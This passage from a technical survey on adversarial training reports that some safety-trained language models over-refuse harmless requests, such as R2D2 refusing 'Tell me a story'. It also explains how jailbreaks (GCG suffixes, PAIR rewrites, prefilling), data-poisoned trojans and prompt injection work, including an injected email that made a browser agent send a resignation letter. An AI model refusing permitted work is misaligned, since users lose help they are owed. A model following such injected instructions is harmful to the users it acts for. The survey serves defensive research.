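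The defender can build these rules into the perturbation set. Ranges and fixed fields are simple to enforce, since the attack can clip a value or leave it unchanged. Relations between fields are harder, because correcting one field may make another invalid. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) measures how badly attacked credit-scoring records break six such relations by summing the squared violations. Its attack, which repairs records repeatedly, fooled the network as often as earlier constrained versions of PGD and came much closer to satisfying the relations.

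The rules can also serve as a defense. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, describes a method that adds engineered constraints which every genuine record satisfies. An attacker who doesn't know about them is likely to break one. The review found that adversarial training was the most common defense for tabular models, with 18 studies, but that few researchers had tested any of these defenses against a range of attacks.

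### Choosing features that attackers cannot exploit

Malware researchers can also change the features. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) argues that small perturbation balls do not fit malware, because an attacker can alter almost any feature of a program's code by adding useless sections or calls. It proposes monotonic detectors, whose score never falls when a feature increases.

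If an attacker can only add to a file, no attack on a monotonic detector works better than leaving the file unchanged, so the robust loss on a malicious file equals its ordinary loss. The toy detector with the score x₁ − 2.5 is monotonic, but the one with the score x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 is not, because adding a /PageLayout keyword lowers its score. The paper also proves that any robust detector amounts to a monotonic one applied to a suitable set of features, so the central problem is choosing the features.

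The guarantee fails if the attacker can remove or disguise a suspicious feature, as EvadeML sometimes can. It also requires ignoring all evidence that a file is harmless. Pierazzi and colleagues note that an earlier monotonic detector for Windows malware had many false positives and caught 13% less malware on average.

### When the simple model is enough

A norm ball is a reasonable model of attacks on digital images. It is less clearly a reasonable model of attacks on physical objects, such as stickers on a road sign. Tong and colleagues compare these physical attacks to attacks on working malware.

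For other data, a defender can run a small trial to test whether feature-space attacks represent real ones. Dyrmishi's results suggest generating a few real attacks and checking whether the feature-space attacks move examples in the same direction, by a similar distance and through the same features. If training on a modest number of feature-space examples doesn't improve the model against the real attacks, more are unlikely to help.

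When the trial fails, Tong's results support correcting the perturbation set before abandoning it, because holding a few features fixed kept the attack fast and closed most of the gap. The evidence for this correction comes from one file type. Tong's group defined conserved features only for binary features and tested only iterative retraining as a defense. If the real changes are too large or irregular for any simple set, as with Dyrmishi's Windows files, the defender has to train on real attacks. McFadden's experiments indicate that these attacks should be as varied as possible and that the defender should add new kinds of change as attackers acquire them.

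## Adversarial training of language models

A large language model reads a prompt and writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but users can often get around this training with a specially written prompt called a jailbreak. In another attack, prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or email so that a model working for a user follows them instead of the user's request. Developers use adversarial training to defend against both attacks.

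A classifier should keep the same label when its input changes slightly, but a language model's reply has no such label. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) explains that the goal is instead to keep the model from producing harmful text, whatever the prompt. A training example therefore usually consists of a harmful request x, a safe reply y (typically a refusal) and a harmful reply ŷ that the attacker wants. Training makes y more likely and ŷ less likely. Because this alone can teach a model to refuse everything, developers add a term to the training objective that preserves its answers to ordinary requests.

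### Real prompts and embeddings

The inner problem is harder too, because PGD needs small steps and text can only change by whole tokens. A common attack appends a string of tokens, called a suffix, to the request. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes. R2D2, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains on suffixes from a slow search called GCG. Finding one adversarial example takes 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes through the model.

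Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, instead attack the model's embeddings, the vectors it looks up for each token. The attacker may move each embedding by an l2 distance of up to ε, set to 5% to 10% of the average embedding's l2 norm. Ten gradient steps are enough to compute the attack. The altered vectors usually match no real tokens, so no user could type the attack, and the method is useful only if the protection carries over to real prompts.

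Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model gives to reply y after prompt x. The attacker picks the allowed δ that makes the harmful reply most likely:

δ = argmax over δ ∈ S of log p(ŷ | x + δ).

The defender then solves

min over θ of E [ −log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) ] + E′ [ −log p(y′ | x′) ].

The terms in the first bracket reward the safe reply and penalize the harmful one, both under attack. E′ is an average over ordinary conversations (x′, y′) without an attack, and it keeps the model useful. The defender's loss is Mazeika's, but the perturbation set is new. The game is not quite zero-sum, since the attacker ignores the probability of the safe reply. Danskin's theorem therefore does not apply, which is also true of BETA training.

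The term log p(ŷ | x + δ) has no lower limit, so training could go on reducing it forever. Xhonneux and colleagues add cut-offs to prevent this in their main method, CAT. Their other method, CAPO, minimizes (h − 1/(2β))², where

h = log [p(y | x + δ) / p₀(y | x)] − log [p(ŷ | x + δ) / p₀(ŷ | x)]

and p₀ is the original model, which reads the prompt without the attack. The number h measures how far training has shifted the model toward the safe reply. The loss is lowest at a finite value of h, which discourages training from moving the model too far from the original, so CAPO needs no ordinary conversations.

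CAPO used 299 times fewer forward and backward passes than R2D2. Phi-3-mini, a small model trained with CAPO, resisted GCG and two attacks that generate readable jailbreaks on all 40 harmful test requests. With only 40 requests, an attack's true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 7%. The adversarial perturbations in training were essential, since another model, Gemma, gained no robustness when trained the same way without them.

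### Refusing the wrong requests

Xhonneux's group also wrote 40 harmless requests in the blunt style of the harmful training examples. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began with "Could you please". It also answered a polite request for bomb-making instructions. Training had apparently taught it to recognize the style of the training prompts as well as their content. The group saw the same tendency in their own models, but these refused far fewer of the 40 harmless requests.

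A model can refuse most requests in conversation and still score well on standard tests of both ability and safety. The ability tests had missed this problem because testers usually run them without the chat template, the formatting that marks a prompt as part of a conversation, though they use it in safety tests.

### Attacks on hidden activations

Latent adversarial training moves the attack deeper into the network. Let f be the layers that turn a text into hidden activations and g the remaining layers that turn those activations into an output. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, use the objective

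min over θ of Σ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) ].

For text generation, yᵢ is a desirable text and L is the ordinary loss for predicting it. This keeps the zero-sum form of the original objective.

Many activations in the ball match no possible input. Casper and colleagues consider this an advantage, because an attack on the activations may trigger a harmful behavior even if nobody has found a prompt that does. They tested the idea on trojans, which are hidden responses that someone plants in a model by poisoning its training data. On Llama-2-7B-chat, latent training removed trojans better than training against embedding attacks with one dataset and worse with another. In some settings, both methods entrenched a trojan further. They did not test jailbreaks.

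Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, did, using an attacker who aims for a specific harmful reply. If a = f(x) is the activation for a harmful request, the attacker minimizes

−log p(ŷ | a + δ) − log(1 − p(y | a + δ)),

and the defender minimizes the same expression with y and ŷ exchanged, plus a term for ordinary requests. For Llama-3-8B, that term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and the trained model's predictions. The penalty −log(1 − p(ŷ | a + δ)) cannot fall below zero, so it needs no cut-off. The attack changes activations only at the positions of the prompt, in four layers spread through the network.

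The next table compares this method with refusal training, which uses the same safe and harmful replies but no perturbations. The figures are percentages for Llama-3-8B. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply.

| Training | Harmless requests answered | Success of rewritten prompts (PAIR) | Success of prefilling | Success of suffixes (GCG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
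| Original model | 100 | 8.9 | 48.8 | 19.7 |
| Refusal training | 100 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 3.9 |
| With embedding and latent attacks | 99.8 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.9 |

Sheshadri and colleagues attacked the embeddings as well as the activations during training, so the activations may account for only part of the gain. On Llama-2, their method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure with over 700 times fewer passes through the model. Llama-3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3% after the training. They could still jailbreak the trained Llama-3 model by hand, for example by presenting a request as a question about history.

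### How well the protection transfers to real text

*MixAT* (2025) tested these methods against a wider range of prompts and found much weaker protection. It also proposes a mixture of discrete and continuous attacks. For each harmful request x, another model writes a set R(x) of persuasive rephrasings, and the perturbation set becomes

{ x′ + δ : x′ ∈ R(x), ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε }.

The embedding attack starts from a real rephrased prompt. By default, half of the training batches use rephrasings and the other half use the original requests.

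The table gives results for Llama-3-8B on 40 harmful requests. "Any attack" is the share of requests for which at least one of seven methods, including simply asking, succeeded. The harmless requests come from XSTest, a set of 250 designed to detect excessive refusals.

| Training | Harmless requests answered | GCG succeeds | PAIR succeeds | Any attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.0 | 47.5 | 67.5 | 90.0 |
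| Embedding attacks (CAT) | 48.4 | 7.5 | 70.0 | 82.5 |
| Latent attacks (Sheshadri's released model) | 63.6 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| Rephrasings only | 84.4 | 52.5 | 22.5 | 70.0 |
| MixAT | 40.0 | 22.5 | 2.5 | 25.0 |
| MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 47.6 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 15.0 |

Training on embedding attacks protected this model well against suffixes but not at all against PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt. Training on rephrasings alone protected against PAIR but not against suffixes. Sheshadri's model did better than either, but it answered only 63.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest, which are meant to look suspicious. It answered 99.8% in the group's own test, which used requests similar in style to the training data.

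MixAT also trades helpfulness for robustness, and its Llama-3 model refused most of the harmless requests. The trade-off was better for Zephyr-7B, which still answered 74% of them. Adding GCG suffixes raised the cost of training Llama-3 from about $8 to $64.

When the researchers trained on rephrasings and embedding attacks separately, at least one attack succeeded on 37.5% of requests to Llama-3, compared with 25% when they applied the embedding attack on top of the rephrasings. Renewing the attacks during training mattered even more, since at least one attack succeeded on 52.5% of requests when they computed all the attacks on the original model before training. This resembles retraining only once on a fixed set of attacks, which Li and Vorobeychik had found gave spam filters little robustness.

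Individual attack success rates may be unreliable. Xhonneux's group reported that PAIR succeeded 40% of the time against the R2D2 version of Zephyr and 10% against their own version. *MixAT* reports 7.5% and 42.5%, nearly the reverse. Both tests used 40 requests from the same collection, so details of the attack or grading probably affected the results.

There is some theory for why the protection transfers. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyzes simplified linear transformers and proves a bound on their error under prompt attacks that falls as the training attack's radius in embedding space grows. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that training on short adversarial suffixes protects against suffixes up to roughly the square of the training length.

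Neither result explains why models trained on embedding attacks may still comply when a user translates a request or puts it in the past tense. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of harmful requests in the training data. PGD finds bad points near each request, but a translated request may be far from all of them. Their remedy is to start from a harmful reply ŷ and let a diffusion language model generate varied prompts that would fit it. The defender then minimizes

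E [ max over δ of ( log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y | x + δ) ) ]

over the generated prompts x, plus a penalty for changing the model's answers to ordinary requests. The attacker and defender share one loss here, so this part of the game is zero-sum again. The researchers generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviors and kept the 16 most effective. They report considerably better robustness than with methods trained on fixed datasets.

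Another weakness is the safe reply used in training, which in Xhonneux's data was always the same short apology. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a model which always opens with a refusal looks perfectly safe in ordinary tests, even if it can't stop once a harmful answer has begun, which is what prefilling attacks exploit. In its method, the model writes a reply to an adversarial prompt while a copy of the model, given the original request, supplies a better next token at each point. The model can then learn to correct itself partway through a reply.

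### Retraining against prompt injection

Developers of commercial models mostly train on attacks in real text. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), it is common to run an automated attacker against a model and then train the model on the attacks that succeed, much as in iterative retraining. When the attack is a prompt injection, the model should usually ignore the injected instruction and finish the user's task rather than refuse, so the training target includes part of the useful behavior.

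*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind adversarially trained Gemini 2.5. The researchers wrote varied conversations in which the model uses tools such as email, then inserted thousands of attacks that had made it reveal private data. To get correct replies, they added a warning to the prompt and kept the replies that completed the user's task without following the attack. They then trained the model to give those replies without the warning. They also used reinforcement learning, which rewards good behavior instead of supplying a reply to copy.

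They first tested the new model on 1,799 prompts with attacks designed for Gemini 2.0. The attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. They then adapted the attacks to Gemini 2.5, with the results below. Training had included the email tool but not the calendar.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (natural language) | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
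| Actor Critic (natural language) | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam Search (random tokens) | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

The average success rate fell by 47 percentage points, but one attack still succeeded almost every time with the calendar. The researchers say that without the adaptive attacks they would have overestimated the model's robustness. As with embedding training on Llama-3, strings of random tokens were easier to stop than fluent text. The two Gemini versions also differ in general ability, which the researchers think may have made natural-language attacks harder to resist.

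Adding a warning against revealing private information lowered TAP's success rate with the calendar from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had already reduced it to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection in this case came from the warning. However, such a warning can also block users who want to share private data with someone they trust.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes retraining its browser agent in response to newly found attacks. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent. In one case, the model wrote an email that made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and released it to all users, but gave no figures for the improvement. It says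 prompt injection, like online scams, will probably never be fully "solved".

### Training the attacker and defender together

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a later and much larger effort at OpenAI. The researchers trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, at the same time as a group of defending models. The attacker earned rewards for successful attacks, and the defenders for resisting them and completing their original tasks. To keep the attacks realizable, the researchers let the attacker change only content that an outsider might control, such as one search result, and gave it no reward for invalid attacks. Training GPT-Red took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's main models.

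In smaller experiments, the attacker's success rate repeatedly rose as it found a new kind of attack and fell as the defender learned to resist it. The defender's robustness on separate tests still rose almost steadily, and later attackers were usually better than earlier ones against every saved version of the defender. This suggests that training did not fall into a cycle like the one Balcan and colleagues found in linear classifiers. Training against an attacker that also learned made the defender more robust than training against a fixed one. With only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so the researchers used several defenders with different weaknesses.

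OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The researchers trained it on the weaker half of a collection of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back whole datasets and all coding tasks. On these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. When GPT-Red made new attacks on it in scenarios from a 2025 public contest, fewer than 4% succeeded. None of the contest's original human attacks worked, though the grader wrongly counted one as a success.

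The last two results are weaker evidence than they appear. The contest attacks targeted earlier models, and Gemini's results show how much better attacks can do when they adapt to the new model. GPT-Red did adapt, but it had also supplied the training attacks, so a different attacker might succeed more often. Wallace and colleagues themselves say that robustness is "far from solved".

Other evidence supports that judgment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that attackers consistently develop new attacks that work on the most advanced models. In September, *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reported that leading models and defenses were still vulnerable to an attacker trained against a series of increasingly robust models. The attacker also succeeded against models not used in its training, and the paper suggests using it to produce new examples for adversarial training.
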